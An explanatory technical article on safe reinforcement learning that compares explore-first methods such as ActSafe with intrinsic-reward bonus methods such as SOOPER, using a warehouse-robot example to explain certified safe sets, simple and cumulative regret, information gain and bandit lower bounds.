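# Explore-then-commit and intrinsic-reward exploration in safe reinforcement learning

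## Safe exploration and the two ways of measuring regret

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent (software that may control a machine) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe exploration is the part of the field concerned with agents whose errors do real damage, and which must therefore avoid harm while learning as well as afterwards.

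A warehouse robot might have two routes for carrying parcels from a loading bay to a shelf. The slow one follows a wide aisle that its engineers have tested and know to be safe. The shorter one runs through a gap between two racks, which nobody has tried at speed. If the gap is safe, a robot that keeps to the aisle wastes time on every trip, but if it isn't, a robot that drives through will hit a rack. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar problem on real hardware, in which a remote-controlled race car has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car starts with a cautious policy that takes a conservative route and learns a more rewarding one as it drives.

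### Reward, cost and the budget

Each trip is an episode: the robot sets off from a start position, drives, and then resets for the next trip. The rule by which it picks an action in each situation is its policy, written π. Along the way it collects reward, say for getting closer to the shelf, and on a separate account it runs up cost, say 1 for each collision. Let J(π) be the total reward that policy π earns in an episode on average, and C(π) the total cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the problem

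maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the safety budget. With d = 0.1, the robot may average at most one collision in ten trips. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, add up reward and cost over a fixed number of steps, while Wendl and colleagues let an episode run on indefinitely and discount later steps. The difference matters for some constants and for little else here.

If each collision only subtracted a penalty from the reward, a fast enough delivery could offset a crash. Wendl and colleagues argue that keeping reward and collisions separate stops an agent from earning high reward through harmful behaviour. However, the budget constrains only an average, so it allows an occasional bad trip. Wendl and colleagues list stricter constraints, which would hold with high probability in particular states, among the open problems.

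A CMDP only requires the final policy to respect the budget. Safe exploration requires every policy used during training to respect it too. If πₙ is the policy the robot runs in episode n, then C(πₙ) ≤ d must hold for every n, including the first. As and colleagues observe that a large body of work on learning in CMDPs relaxes this requirement and allows violations during training.

### Certifying a policy before running it

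The robot does not know the cost C(π) of a policy in advance. This cost depends on the dynamics, which determine how the robot's next state follows from its current state and action. The robot knows the dynamics only roughly at first, so it learns a model of them from the trips it has made.

For each state and action, the model predicts a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. This σ is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can remove. It is separate from the noise in the environment. For example, enough braking will reveal how slippery the floor is on average, but the wheels may still slip a little differently on every run. Multiplying σ by a factor β gives an error band, μ ± βσ. The model is calibrated if, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ, the true dynamics lie inside the band at every state and action and after every episode.

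Suppose the model predicts that, at a certain speed, the robot's stopping distance is μ = 0.8 metres, with σ = 0.1 and β = 2, so the plausible distances run from 0.6 to 1.0 metres. A planner that used the mean would let the robot start braking 0.9 metres from a rack, while one that used the worst plausible value would require at least 1.0 metres.

The same reasoning works for whole policies. Call Fₙ the set of all models that fit inside the error bands after n episodes. The certified safe set is then

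Sₙ = {π : the largest C(π) under any model in Fₙ is at most d}.

If the true dynamics are in Fₙ, the true cost of a certified policy cannot exceed its worst-case cost, which is within budget. The safety argument rests entirely on this condition, so it is only as reliable as the calibration of Fₙ. Both papers also intersect the bands from all past episodes, so a model that has been ruled out is never readmitted. Worst-case costs therefore never increase, and a certified policy stays certified.

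This depends on two assumptions, the first of which is that the bands contain the true dynamics. For their theoretical results, As and colleagues and Wendl and colleagues both assume that the dynamics belong to the class of functions described by a known kernel, with a known bound on their complexity. (A kernel is a formula for how closely a function's values at two different inputs are related.) Under that assumption, a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that gives μ and σ in closed form, is calibrated for a suitable β. There is no such theorem for neural networks. Practitioners instead train several networks on the same data, use their disagreement as σ, and must test by experiment whether the resulting bands contain the truth.

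The other assumption is that the robot starts with at least one policy known to be safe. Without prior knowledge, it could not certify any policy as safe, because every policy would be dangerous under some plausible model. As and colleagues therefore assume an initial set of safe policies. Wendl and colleagues assume a cautious prior policy that meets the budget under every model the robot considers plausible before its first real trip. Such a policy might come from a simulator or from old driving data. In the warehouse example, it is to drive along the wide aisle.

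### Expansion, the third task

A learning agent has to divide its effort between exploration (trying actions to learn about them) and exploitation (taking the actions that already seem best). Under a safety constraint, it also has to satisfy that constraint.

Suppose the route through the gap would actually cause 0.04 collisions per trip, within the budget of 0.1. The robot has never taken a fast turn on this floor, so its error bands are wide, and under the worst plausible model the route causes 0.4 collisions per trip. The robot is therefore not allowed to use the route, even though it is safe and the best one available. Wendl and colleagues state that an optimal policy may start outside the certified set because of the pessimism that protects the agent.

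In unconstrained problems, optimism is a well-tried way of dealing with unknown options. The agent scores each policy by the most favourable plausible model and runs the policy with the highest score. An untested route looks attractive because it is untested, so the agent tries it, and either the route is as good as hoped or the new data correct the model. Thompson sampling achieves something similar by drawing one plausible model at random and acting as if it were true. Both methods rely on the agent being free to try any policy. The robot may choose only among certified policies, so the reward it might gain by using the gap does not affect where it drives. Once it has established that the aisle is the best certified route, it can keep driving the aisle forever, and trips down the aisle at walking pace reveal almost nothing about fast turns. As and colleagues conclude that optimism and Thompson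 sampling do not address the need to enlarge the safe set, since both seek reward.

A different kind of trip would help. Suppose there is an empty yard behind the loading bay, with the same concrete floor and nothing to hit. Fast turns in the yard are certified but deliver no parcels. Because the robot obeys the same physics in the yard as in the gap, each turn narrows the error bands for both. After a few such trips, the worst-case figure for the gap might drop from 0.4 to 0.08, which is under budget, and the route joins the certified set. These trips are an example of expansion, which means collecting data that reduce uncertainty about cost, including data from places where the agent expects little reward.

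Reward-seeking does not always fail. If the best certified route happened to include some fast turns, the robot would expand its safe set while doing its job. Deliberate expansion also has limits. If no floor outside the gap resembles the floor inside it, no certified trip can show whether the gap is safe. The theorems allow for this. As and colleagues compare their final policy with the best one in a reachable set, which contains whatever a fixed number of expansion steps could certify if the dynamics were known to a set precision. Wendl and colleagues require that, from every state, the prior policy incurs no more cost than the optimal policy would. Where this condition fails, they say, their algorithm converges to the best policy that is safely reachable from the prior, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

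### Simple regret and cumulative regret

The trips to the yard earn no reward, and the caution delays the robot's use of its best route. Regret, the standard measure of such losses, has two versions. Let π⋆ be the best allowed policy (subject to the reachability proviso above), πₙ the policy that the agent runs in episode n, and π̂ the policy that it outputs after N episodes of learning.

Simple regret: r(N) = J(π⋆) − J(π̂)

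Cumulative regret: R(N) = [J(π⋆) − J(π₁)] + [J(π⋆) − J(π₂)] + … + [J(π⋆) − J(π_N)]

Simple regret is how much less reward the final policy collects than the best policy that satisfies the safety constraint. Cumulative regret adds up this shortfall over every episode of training. Neither formula includes safety cost, so a policy that exceeds the cost budget can even have negative regret, since it may collect more reward than the best allowed policy. The safety constraint therefore has to be stated separately, as Wendl and colleagues do.

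Suppose the best allowed policy earns 10 per episode, and two robots learn for five episodes each. Each robot outputs the last policy it ran.

| | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 | Cumulative regret | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late bloomer (reward) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 0 = 32 | 0 |
| Steady performer (reward) | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15 | 3 |

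The late bloomer has zero simple regret, but its cumulative regret is more than twice its rival's. Which measure is appropriate depends on what the five episodes were for. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Initial Pure Exploration* (Putta and Tulabandhula, 2017) gives the examples of a student who takes practice tests before the real ones and a robot that has a few practice rounds before a competition. Practice results don't count in either case, so simple regret at the end of practice is the right measure. A robot that learns while delivering customers' parcels has no practice rounds, so every poor trip counts and cumulative regret is the right measure.

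A bound on cumulative regret gives a bound on expected simple regret, but the reverse does not hold. If an agent runs N episodes and then outputs the policy from one of them, chosen uniformly at random, its expected simple regret is the average of the N shortfalls, R(N)/N. This is 15/5 = 3 for the steady performer and 32/5 = 6.4 for the late bloomer.

The second figure looks odd because the late bloomer's last policy was perfect. The random draw converts a bound on cumulative regret into a bound on expected simple regret, and an agent with good reason to trust its latest policy should output that policy instead. But the conversion makes a bound on cumulative regret useful even to someone who cares only about the final policy. If R(N) is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than N, then R(N)/N tends to zero. With R(N) = 10√N, for example, the expected simple regret is 1 after 100 episodes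 and 0.1 after 10,000.

A bound on simple regret gives no comparable bound on cumulative regret. If the late bloomer ran for 1,000 episodes, with a reward of 2 in each of the first 999 and 10 in the last, its simple regret would still be zero, but its cumulative regret would be 7,992. Wendl and colleagues' main complaint about earlier work on safe exploration, including ActSafe, is that a theorem about the final policy doesn't limit how much reward is lost before it.

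Low cumulative regret is not always preferable, because an agent that seeks reward in every episode soon settles on a policy that looks good and stops testing the alternatives, so it learns about them slowly. Putta and Tulabandhula compared the two aims on a toy problem, a chain of ten states with a reward at either end. The purely reward-seeking algorithm drew a plausible model in each episode and ran the best policy for it. The other did the same in a fraction of the episodes, and in the rest kept redrawing until it found a model with a different best policy. Over 1,000 episodes, the first algorithm's simple regret fell much more slowly. The chain is tiny and has no safety constraint, so it is weak evidence about robots, but the tension is general enough that theorists have proved trade-offs between the two regrets.

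### How hard the dynamics are to learn

Either kind of regret bound must depend on how much there is to learn. A robot will learn the grip of a uniform floor after a few turns, but will take far longer if the grip changes every half metre. Information gain, written Γ, measures this. *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2021) defines it as the maximum amount of information that a set of noisy observations can reveal about an unknown function.

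For a Gaussian process there is an exact formula. Collect the kernel's values for all pairs among n observed inputs in a matrix K, and let ρ be the variance of the noise. The observations then carry ½ log det(I + K/ρ) units of information about the function, and Γ is the largest value that any choice of n inputs can achieve. (Some authors leave out the ½.)

If the function's value at each input has variance 1 before any data arrive, and the noise also has variance 1, one observation yields an information gain of ½ log 2, about 0.35. Two observations at unrelated inputs yield twice that, about 0.69. Two at the same input yield only ½ log 3, about 0.55, because the second partly repeats the first. If every input were unrelated to every other, Γ would grow in proportion to n and learning would never get easier. The smoother the function, the more each observation reveals about nearby inputs,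 and the sooner new observations become redundant.

The two usual reference kernels are the squared-exponential, which describes very smooth functions, and the Matérn, which describes rougher ones. The Matérn kernel has a smoothness parameter ν and becomes the squared-exponential as ν goes to infinity. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (Janz, Akhavan and Tsybakov, 2026) gives growth rates for both that are exact up to constant factors. In the table, m is the number of input dimensions. The last two columns show the factor by which Γ grows when the number of observations increases tenfold, for m = 2 and ignoring constants.

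| Kernel | Growth of Γ | From 1,000 to 10,000 observations | From 1 million to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | (log n)^(m+1) / (log log n)^m | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | n^(m/(2ν+m)) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | n^(m/(2ν+m)) | 4.6 | 4.6 |

With the smooth kernel, the returns from more data keep diminishing, while with the rough kernel every tenfold increase in data multiplies the information gained by the same factor.

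*Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) came close to these rates for the squared-exponential kernel, with a bound of (log n)^(m+1), but its bound for the Matérn kernel was much looser. With m = 2 and ν = 5/2, its exponent was 6/11, while the true one is 2/7. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, brought the Matérn bound down to the right exponent, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof requires a technical condition on the kernel's eigenfunctions. Janz and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, nobody has verified this condition for either kernel, and they give a proof that doesn't need it.

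The exponents matter because Γ is a factor in the regret bound. Vakili and colleagues cite a bound of order Γ√n, up to logarithmic factors, for a popular optimistic algorithm in the simpler setting where each episode is a single choice. That bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than √n, which for the Matérn kernel means 2ν > m. With two input dimensions, this condition holds for ν = 5/2 but not for ν = 1/2, where the bound is vacuous. (A more elaborate algorithm achieves √(Γn), which is sublinear whenever Γ is.) In a CMDP the inputs are state-action pairs, so m grows quickly. For example, a robot with four state variables and two controls has m = 6 and would need ν > 3. Janz and colleagues point out that the width of the error bands also depends on Γ. Dynamics that are hard to learn therefore also keep β large, which keeps the certified safe set small.

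Two families of algorithms correspond to the two measures. Explore-first methods, such as ActSafe, gather information for a set number of episodes without regard to the task reward, then exploit what they have learned. Explore-then-commit is the strict form, with no exploration after the first phase. The guarantee for an explore-first method is usually a bound on simple regret. Bonus methods, such as Wendl and colleagues' SOOPER, maximise the task reward plus an intrinsic reward in every episode. The intrinsic reward is for visiting regions where the model's predictions are still uncertain, and the guarantee is usually a bound on cumulative regret.

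## The case for exploring first

The warehouse robot could not use the gap until it had made some fast turns in the yard, and delivering parcels would not have taken it there. An explore-first method schedules such trips before starting the task.

Two common ways of keeping a learning agent safe do not ensure that it explores, so the robot might never leave the aisle. In the first, a safety filter sits between an ordinary agent and the machine and replaces any action it cannot certify. As and colleagues point out that a filter can make exploration arbitrarily bad, so the agent is not guaranteed to find a good policy. Other methods maximise reward inside the certified set without trying to enlarge it, which As and colleagues say is true of most model-based work on safe reinforcement learning.

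Exploring first also has advantages that have little to do with safety. A dynamics model learned without any particular reward can be used for several tasks, since the floor has the same grip whether the robot is carrying parcels or sweeping. A new robot also often has a commissioning period before its deliveries count, when poor trips matter little as long as they are safe.

### SafeOpt, StageOpt and a Mars rover

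The approach grew out of Bayesian optimisation, in which an algorithm tunes a handful of settings by trying them one at a time and uses a Gaussian process to predict the results of settings it has not yet tried. In 2015 Yanan Sui and colleagues added a safety requirement and called the new algorithm SafeOpt. It starts from settings known to be safe, and the result of every trial must stay above a threshold. The problem consists only of settings and results, with no states or dynamics. According to As and colleagues, the methods that descend from SafeOpt need remarkably little data on real systems, and have been used to tune legged robots and deep brain stimulation. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2018, first expands the set of settings known to be safe and then searches that set for the best one.

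*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) applies the two-stage scheme to an agent that moves around. Its example is a Mars rover that can detect whether ground is safe only from close up. The result of each move is known in advance, but the rover has to learn how safe each place is and how much reward it holds. Every place it visits must have a safety value of at least h. To assess places it has not visited, the rover uses a Gaussian process and an assumed limit, L, on how fast safety can change with distance.

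Suppose h = 0.5 and L = 0.2 per metre, and the lower end of the error band at the rover's position is 0.9. Safety cannot then fall below 0.5 within 2 metres, so the rover can certify everything inside that radius. If further measurements raise the lower end to 1.1, the radius grows to 3 metres. The rover also checks that it can reach a place and return safely, since it could otherwise get stuck in a safe hollow surrounded by unsafe slopes.

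The rover chooses its next destination from what Wachi and Sui call expanders, certified places that would allow it to certify new ground if their safety turned out to be at the top of the error band. It drives to the expander with the widest band, measures, and repeats until every expander's band is narrower than a chosen width. It then plans for reward, scoring each certified place by the top of its reward band, so it keeps exploring, but no longer to learn about safety. Wachi and Sui chose this order for a practical reason. Once the safe region is fixed, the agent can ignore its uncertainty about safety and solve an ordinary reward problem.

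Their theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the rover stays safe throughout and follows a near-optimal policy on all but t\* time steps. The theorem gives no guarantee about reward on those steps. The number t\* grows with the size of the region the rover could ever certify, the time it needs to travel between distant places, and the inverse square of the chosen width. Wachi and Sui concede that exploring until every band is narrow often sacrifices reward, and they propose a rule, ES², for stopping sooner. For t\* to be finite, the problem must also have some regularity. Xiong, Du and Huang, in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, note that a 2021 algorithm by Wachi and colleagues has no upper bound on its exploration time, which can be infinite when the states are just entries in a table.

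### An exploration episode in ActSafe

ActSafe, by As and colleagues, addresses nearly the reverse of the rover's problem, because the agent knows the reward and cost of each state and action but not the dynamics. Earlier methods in the SafeOpt line kept an explicit set of safe settings, which restricted them to simple controllers with a few parameters. ActSafe leaves the safe set implicit in a learned dynamics model, and As and colleagues trained policies with 750,000 parameters for tasks with camera images.

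An agent running ActSafe begins with only the initial safe policies. At the start of exploration episode n, it looks for the policy π in Sₙ and the plausible model f in Fₙ that together maximise

the expected value of ‖σ(s₀, a₀)‖ + ‖σ(s₁, a₁)‖ + … + ‖σ(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})‖,

where T is the number of steps in an episode and the states and actions are those that π would produce if f were true. The bars combine the uncertainties about the separate state variables into a single number. The task reward does not appear anywhere in the expression.

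On a three-step trip, driving down the aisle might have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.3, while turning fast in the yard might have 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, which sum to 1.3. The gap would give 2.0, but it is not yet certified, so the robot goes to the yard, the certified option with the highest sum. After several visits the yard's sum will have dropped, and another certified policy will have the highest sum.

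The robot searches over models as well as policies because the dynamics affect where a trip takes it, and therefore what it learns. If a turn might either hold or end in a slide across an unvisited corner of the yard, the robot plans as if it will slide. This is the same optimism that a reward-seeking agent uses, applied to information instead of reward. It does not endanger anyone, because the robot uses the worst plausible model to decide which policies are in Sₙ.

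The robot then runs the chosen policy, adds the T observed transitions to its data, refits μ and σ, discards any models that no longer fit, and updates the safe set.

### The expansion rule and the distance D

For their proofs, As and colleagues let new policies into the safe set only as neighbours of old ones. Let Pₙ(π′) be the largest cost that π′ has under any model in Fₙ. A new policy π joins if some π′ already in the set satisfies

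Pₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D(π, π′) is an upper limit on how much more π can cost than π′. If Δ is the distance between the actions that the two policies would take in a given state, D is the average, over trips driven with π′, of the sum over all T steps of

min{L_c Δ, 2C_max} + T C_max min{L_f Δ/√ρ, 1}.

Here C_max is the largest possible cost in one step, ρ is again the variance of the noise, and L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the next state can change when the action changes. The part before the plus sign covers the immediate difference in cost. The rest covers later costs, since a different action may lead to a different state, and from there the formula allows for the maximum cost on each of T steps. Noise appears in the denominator because, when the expected outcomes of two actions are much closer together than the noise, the robot will end up in much the same places either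 way.

This limit is very cautious. Suppose T = 20, C_max, L_c and L_f all equal 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.1, and π′ has a worst-case cost of 0.04 against a budget of 0.1. If π differs from π′ by Δ at every step, then D = 20 × (Δ + 20Δ/0.1) = 4,020Δ. The remaining budget of 0.06 allows a Δ of about 0.000015. If the actions are speeds in metres per second, the robot would need around 67,000 such enlargements to get from 1 to 2 metres per second, even if each new policy left as much of the budget unused as the last.

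Nobody runs the rule in this form. As and colleagues say it is generally hard to evaluate in continuous spaces, and D is an average over trips on the real system, whose dynamics the agent does not know. They value the rule for what it implies about exploration. More data will not shrink D but will shrink Pₙ(π′). To certify new policies, the agent therefore has to reduce its uncertainty about the ones it already has, which it does by searching for large σ.

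The practical version drops D and admits any policy whose own worst-case cost is within budget, as in the earlier definition of the certified safe set. The resulting set can include policies that the theoretical set excludes, although As and colleagues describe it as a conservative subset. In the warehouse, data from the yard brought the worst-case cost of the gap route down to 0.08, so the practical rule admits it. The neighbour rule would also require a chain of certified policies linking the gap route to the aisle, and some of the routes in between may run into a rack. Dropping D does not weaken the safety argument, which needs only that the error bands contain the true dynamics, but the theorem about reward applies to the neighbour rule.

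### Theorem 4.8 and the length of exploration

After n\* exploration episodes, the theoretical version of ActSafe outputs the policy in Sₙ whose reward is highest under its least favourable plausible model. Theorem 4.8 has two parts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs stays within the budget. With the same probability, the reward of the output policy is within ε of the best in a reachable set. The theorem takes n\* to be the smallest number that satisfies

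n\*/(Γβ⁴) ≥ (H + 1) T⁶ A/ε²,

where H is the number of expansions that define the reachable set, and A gathers up constants such as the number of state variables and the largest reward or cost in a step. (The theorem and its proof disagree about whether to divide one of these constants by the noise level, which changes A but none of the exponents shown.)

The proof of safety starts with the initial policies, which are safe by assumption. If π joins because of its neighbour π′, the true cost of π satisfies C(π) ≤ C(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ Pₙ(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

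The proof about reward depends on how fast uncertainty falls. For any policy, the cost under a plausible model differs from the true cost by at most a constant times β times the summed σ along the policy's path, and the same bound holds for reward. ActSafe always picks the certified policy with the largest sum under an optimistic model, so the uncertainty along the paths it takes limits the uncertainty remaining along any other certified policy's path. Γ limits the total uncertainty the agent can encounter over N episodes, so the largest remaining sum shrinks roughly in proportion to β√(Γ/N). Eventually all plausible models give the same cost and reward, to within ε, for every policy in the set. Any policy with a neighbour whose true cost leaves room for D and a margin of ε then joins the set, which completes one expansion. The agent has to repeat this process H times and then learn once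 more about the newest members, which gives the factor H + 1.

The table shows what happens to the right-hand side of the condition when one quantity changes and the rest stay as they are.

| Change | The requirement grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| Halve ε | 4 |
| Double T | 64 |
| Raise H from 4 to 9 | 2 |
| Raise the number of state variables from 4 to 16 | about 31 |

A trip that lasts twice as long will usually earn about twice the reward, so an engineer might accept an ε twice as large, which would reduce the factor from 64 to 16.

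These factors apply directly to the number of episodes only if Γ and β stay fixed, but both grow with n\*. For the usual Gaussian-process error bands, β grows roughly as √Γ, so β⁴ grows roughly as Γ² and the left-hand side as n\*/Γ³. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and two input dimensions, Γ grows as n^(2/7), so the left-hand side grows only as n^(1/7). Halving ε then takes 4⁷, or 16,384, times as many episodes. For rougher dynamics, it may be impossible to satisfy the condition at all, because the left-hand side grows without limit only if ν is larger than the number of input dimensions. For the robot with four state variables and two controls, that means ν > 6. The theorem is therefore better read as a proof that a finite exploration phase can be enough than as a way to calculate its length.

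The theorem also compares against only the best policy in the reachable set, which may be worse than the best safe policy overall. The reachable set starts with the initial safe policies. Each expansion adds the policies π that have a neighbour π′ in the set with C(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d − ε, where C is now the true cost. Suppose the best policy in this set earns 7 per episode and the best safe policy overall earns 10. With ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only a reward of at least 6.9. A larger H may add better policies to the set, but it also lengthens the exploration phase. No value of H will bring in the best safe policy if every chain of small changes leading to it passes through policies that exceed the budget.

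### After the switch

The practical version of ActSafe keeps exploring after n\*. In each later episode, it picks the policy and plausible model with the highest task reward, subject to the worst-case cost staying within d. It then runs the policy, records the data and updates the model, as before. Further learning is often necessary in this second phase, according to As and colleagues.

This makes ActSafe an explore-first method, but not a strict explore-then-commit one. (The small Gaussian-process experiments, in which the agent explored for ten episodes and then planned with the model it had, are closer to the strict form.) Switching to the second phase too early also does less harm than the theorem would suggest, because the agent can still repair its model. However, Theorem 4.8 concerns a policy chosen pessimistically with respect to reward, while the practical version chooses optimistically,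 so the guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

### Exploration without any reward

ActSafe's exploration phase does not use the task reward, and the proof uses only that reward's largest possible value per step. One run of n\* episodes is therefore enough to find, for any reward function within that bound, a policy within ε of the best reachable one. This guarantee holds for all such reward functions at once with probability 1 − δ, because that is the probability that the error bands contain the true dynamics, which does not depend on the task. An operator could therefore explore first and choose the robot's task later. The safety cost must stay the same, however, because it determined which policies the agent was allowed to try.

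Reinforcement learning theorists call this setting reward-free exploration, and Xiong and colleagues trace it to a 2020 paper by Jin and colleagues. The agent explores with no reward signal, then receives a reward function and must plan a near-optimal policy from the data it has already collected. Most of the theory deals with problems with a finite number of states and actions.

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Ruiquan Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports that reward-free exploration needs almost no extra samples when it must also be safe. As Xiong and colleagues describe the setting, the agent starts with safe baseline policies, knows the true costs, and keeps its expected violation at zero while exploring. These conditions closely resemble ActSafe's. If the result extends beyond finite problems, the safety constraint adds little to the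 number of samples needed to explore first.

Xiong and colleagues do not use the baseline policies. Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and treats each state as safe until the data suggest otherwise, so it is bound to make mistakes. The violation at each step is the amount by which the state's cost exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a state with cost 0.5 adds 0.2 to the total violation. A state with cost 0.1 adds nothing, and it does not cancel the earlier excess, as it could under a budget on average cost. The total violation grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, up to logarithmic factors, so the average violation per step shrinks toward zero. Mistakes along the way would be acceptable for a robot that bumps into cardboard boxes, but hardly for one that works next to people.

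For small ε, their algorithm needs data in proportion to T⁴/ε². Once again, halving ε quadruples the requirement. Doubling the episode length T multiplies it by 16, compared with 64 for ActSafe's bound. The requirement also grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so the method can't be used for a robot whose position and speed vary continuously.

In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) study an agent with no safety constraint that maximises the task reward plus an uncertainty bonus, λσ. As λ goes to infinity, the agent seeks only uncertainty. They also report a bound on how much data such purely exploratory algorithms need. ActSafe's exploration phase does what a bonus method would do if its bonus weight were infinite and it had to stay within a safe set.

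Sukhija and colleagues also avoid some of the computation. Searching over policies and plausible models together is computationally demanding, and the most efficient solvers they know of do it by giving the planner one imaginary control for each state variable. A simulated humanoid with 67 state variables and 21 real controls would then have 88 controls. Their own algorithm plans with only the mean prediction μ and gets its optimism from the σ term. In their Gaussian-process experiments, the method with imaginary controls took roughly three times as much computing time. A safe version of their algorithm would still need a separate calculation for the pessimistic check on cost.

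### Practice rounds

Putta and Tulabandhula address the case where performance during practice doesn't count. They propose posterior sampling for pure exploration (PSPE) for the practice phase, the algorithm that sometimes redraws its model until it finds one with a different best policy. When evaluation begins, the agent keeps everything it has learned and switches to PSRL, the purely reward-seeking algorithm. The agent doesn't need to know in advance when evaluation will begin.

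Let p be the fraction of practice episodes in which the agent runs the best policy for the first model it draws. Putta and Tulabandhula carry over results from the simpler bandit setting, where the probability of choosing a wrong policy eventually falls exponentially with the number of practice episodes. PSPE achieves the fastest possible rate if p has the right value for the problem. If that value is unknown, p = ½ still gives at least half the fastest rate, so PSPE needs at most about twice as much practice in the long run. The results do not cover p = 1, which is PSRL.

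In a ten-state chain where a move to the right succeeds nine times out of ten, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies. The best is to keep moving right, which has an expected reward of about 0.39. A value of p near 0.25 reduced simple regret fastest. Exploring at random was highly inefficient because an agent has to move in one direction many times in a row before it learns anything about the far end.

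Putta and Tulabandhula then varied the length of practice from 0 to 1,000 episodes and followed each practice phase with 1,000 episodes of PSRL. Lower simple regret at the end of practice was highly correlated with lower cumulative regret during evaluation. Some of this correlation would be expected with any algorithm, since longer practice lowers both figures. The result still supports the main assumption behind a practice phase, that learning which policy is best leads to more reward later. But Putta and Tulabandhula leave a theorem for PSPE followed by PSRL to future work. Their agent could also try anything during practice. Under a safety constraint, the warehouse robot would have to learn that most of its options were safe before it could try them.

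### A policy that nobody will run again

The most obvious objection to exploring first is that it trains the wrong policy. The agent spends n\* episodes getting better at finding places where its model is uncertain before it learns to deliver parcels. When the policy is a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters, this throws away a lot of training. The data may also be poorly targeted. ActSafe considers all certified policies when exploring, so a robot that will only drive from the loading bay to the shelf may first learn how it handles when reversing in circles.

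Supporters of exploring first can reply that exploration is meant to produce a model of the dynamics and a larger safe set rather than a policy, and that the model and safe set remain useful for the next task. Suppose a robot explores for 300 episodes and forgoes a reward of 8 in each, or 2,400 in total, and then performs any new task almost perfectly from the start. A robot that learns each task from scratch forgoes 600 per task. Their total losses are about equal after four tasks, and the robot that explored first is ahead from the fifth task on.

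The rival can usually reuse its model too, but only for the parts of the warehouse it passed through on earlier tasks. If this halves its loss on every task after the first, the explorer doesn't pull ahead until the eighth task. The calculation also holds only if the floor doesn't change, because wear or a new coating would make the old data misleading. A robot that has only one route to learn, and customers waiting from the first day, will never make up the 2,400.

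## How the two guarantees compare

SOOPER's theorem bounds the total reward lost over all N episodes, whereas ActSafe's bounds only the shortfall of the policy that exploration produces. Wendl and colleagues present SOOPER's guarantee as an improvement because it covers performance during learning as well as at the end. However, a guarantee that covers more episodes can be weaker for each one. Which of these two is stronger depends on how long the agent runs, how smooth the dynamics are and how the prior policy behaves.

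### Two theorems about bandits

Theorists understand the trade-off best in the multi-armed bandit, where an agent chooses repeatedly among fixed options that give random rewards. This setting has no states, dynamics or safety constraint. The two bandit results below are lower bounds on regret that hold for every algorithm of the stated kind, whereas the theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER are upper bounds, each for a single algorithm.

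Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2009), in *Pure Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits Problems*, consider options that pay 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Take any rule for choosing options, and any function g such that the rule's expected cumulative regret after n rounds is at most a constant times g(n) on every such problem. (The constant may differ between problems.) Now take any set of at least three options with different probabilities, none of them equal to 1. For some constant b ≥ 0 and some ordering of the options, the expected simple regret after n rounds is at least

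(Δ/2) e^(−b g(n)),

however the agent picks its final recommendation. Here Δ is the difference in average reward between the best option and the runner-up. The ordering matters because a rule that always favoured the option listed first might otherwise succeed by luck.

The best possible g is log n, for which the lower limit becomes (Δ/2) n^(−b). Simple regret then falls only as a power of n, while an agent that tries all options equally often can make it fall exponentially. Suppose an agent with low cumulative regret tries each inferior option about 10 log n times, and the chance of misjudging an option after k tries is e^(−0.05k). After 10,000 rounds, the agent has tried each inferior option about 92 times and has a 1% chance of misjudging it. An agent that divides the same rounds equally among three options has tried each about 3,333 times, and its chance of error is negligible.

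This theorem has little bearing on SOOPER, whose regret bound grows at least as fast as √N. With g(n) = √n, the lower limit is a constant times e^(−b√n), which soon becomes tiny. The theorem only matters for algorithms with much lower cumulative regret than anyone has proved for safe exploration. Even for those, the penalty can take a long time to appear. Bubeck and colleagues note that for moderate n, a rule designed for low cumulative regret may still give better recommendations than equal division.

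In *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, Garivier, Lattimore and Kaufmann (2016) study how much strict commitment increases regret. They consider two options whose rewards are normally distributed with variance 1 and whose averages differ by Δ. An explore-then-commit strategy alternates between the options until a stopping rule is met, then chooses one for all remaining rounds. The results cover strategies whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds, N, on every such problem. They give the leading term of the regret as N goes to infinity.

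| Strategy | Lowest regret if the agent knows Δ | Lowest regret if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any | log N / (2Δ) | 2 log N / Δ |
| Explore-then-commit, with the data deciding when to stop | log N / Δ | 4 log N / Δ |
| Explore-then-commit, with a length set in advance | 4 log N / Δ | No logarithmic rate for every Δ |

With N = 10,000 and Δ = 0.5, an agent that does not know Δ loses about 37 if it never commits and about 74 if it does. The agent that commits loses twice as much because it alternates between the two options before committing. After k tries of each, its estimate of the difference between them has variance 2/k. An agent that never commits soon spends most rounds on the option that looks better, so it learns that option's average with almost no added loss. Its estimate of the difference then has variance close to 1/k, where k counts only tries of the other option.

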